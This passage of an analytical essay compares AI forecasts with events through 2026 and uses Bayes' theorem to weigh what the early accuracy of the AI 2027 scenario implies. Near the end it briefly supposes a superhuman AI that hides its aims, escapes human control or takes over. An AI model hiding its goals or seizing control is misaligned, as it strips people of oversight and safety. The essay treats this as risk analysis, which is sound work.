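A pace of 70% to 90% means little until we know how other forecasters did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups, partly using figures from LEAP, a panel that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous eighteen months. Experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it. Todd thinks that anyone who expected what those company heads promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

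| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of programming tasks at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
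| Combined yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the first two rows understate how far off the others were. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. They were asked when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each, and their median answer was nearly thirty years too late. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

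*AI 2027* did very well by comparison, since it was only months too fast overall while other scenarios were years too slow. But even it underestimated revenue, giving its leading company an annualized $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's figure was about $65 billion.

People who followed AI closely made similar mistakes with and without a story, so the story format was probably not the cause. In a survey that AI Digest ran at the start of 2025, participants gave numbers without any plot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the results together with the AI Futures Project, which notes that these forecasters also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the true figure was 81%, and that they predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue.

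Short-term forecasts that aren't part of a scenario are also hard to get right. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 made since 2018 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That is a respectable score because the report deliberately predicts unlikely events, and it makes Kokotajlo's 54% over three years look even better. The two scores are not strictly comparable, though, because nobody has matched the predictions for difficulty.

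These comparisons need caution because the forecasts cover a single period in which AI sped up. Everyone who expected fast progress looks good, whether they had sound reasons or were simply enthusiastic. If investors had lost interest in 2025, the heads of AI companies would now have the worst record and the superforecasters perhaps the best. Todd, whose forecast was too slow, says nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he guessed halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend.

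The cautious forecasters were also right that there would be no large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now, as Todd and most of the panel expected. Superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but that doesn't show they are wrong about takeover. In the survey of Carlsmith's premises, they gave a high chance that people would build powerful AI and a low chance that people would fail to contain it. Events since then have tested only the first forecast.

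### How far early accuracy supports the later chapters

Collier told Kokotajlo that the accuracy of his 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, worried her because she had found parts of *AI 2027* implausible. She asked how much his record should change her mind, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said that *AI 2027* predicts fewer years ahead than the earlier story but has to get more technological changes right. *What 2026 Looks Like* had to predict chatbots, models that reason in writing, and agents. *AI 2027* also has to predict huge teams of AI systems, models that keep learning as they work, entirely new designs, and an explosion in the speed of research.

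Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how far to go. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that the scenario's model of the future is right, meaning that AI will soon automate its own development and quickly become superhuman. Suppose also that the early chapters had a 60% chance of matching events as well as they have if the model is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The new probability is

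(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 18%

The early match nearly doubles the reader's confidence in the model, but still leaves it much more likely to be wrong than right. The result depends on the ratio between 60% and 30%, so it matters whether other views predicted something different. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expected much the same events until strong AGI arrives. For a reader choosing between the model and their view, the ratio might be closer to 60% against 55%, which would raise the probability only from 10% to about 11%.

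Applying the rule again for every prediction that came true would also be a mistake, because the predictions are not independent. Revenue, data centres, electricity and test scores all rose partly because investors kept putting money into AI, so someone who expected only the investment boom would have predicted most of these increases. Together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Treating them as five independent matches, each twice as likely if the model is right, would wrongly take the reader from 10% to 78%.

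METR's estimate is better evidence because the two views disagree about it more. If AI were going to remain a normal technology for decades, we would not expect it to be nearly doubling the pace of its own development already, and Narayanan and Kapoor said that repeated self-improvement would count against their thesis. The weight a reader gives the estimate should depend on how far they trust a partly redacted measurement. Forecasters also disagree. Newsroom America reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, gives a 26% chance of very fast AI progress driven by automated research by the end of 2027, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by then.

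The reader's starting figure also matters. Kokotajlo told Collier that people overuse the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that economists who applied it two hundred years ago would not have believed anything that has happened since. Collier answered that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo accepted this but added that whether a claim fits the past depends on which trend you extend. Their exchange doesn't settle what the starting figure should be, so the 10% in the example is only an assumption.

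Even a reader who becomes confident about the speed of progress has learned little about how the scenario would end. Suppose they think AI has a 30% chance of taking over if it becomes superhuman on the scenario's schedule. Raising the probability of that schedule from 10% to 18% raises the chance of a takeover by this route from 3% to 5.4%. The 30% doesn't change, because revenue and test scores provide no evidence about what a superhuman AI would want, whether it could hide its aims, or whether people would stop it.

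All the evidence so far, including the grades, concerns the years before superhuman AI, when people still make the decisions. A writer could predict those years correctly and still be wrong about everything that follows.

Checking scenarios against events may also become harder just as it starts to matter more. Newsroom America notes MIT Technology Review's concern that companies may stop releasing their best models once these are worth more as internal tools than as products. The decisive events in *AI 2027* mostly happen inside one company, out of public view. METR's estimate already relies on unreleased models and non-public data. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview.
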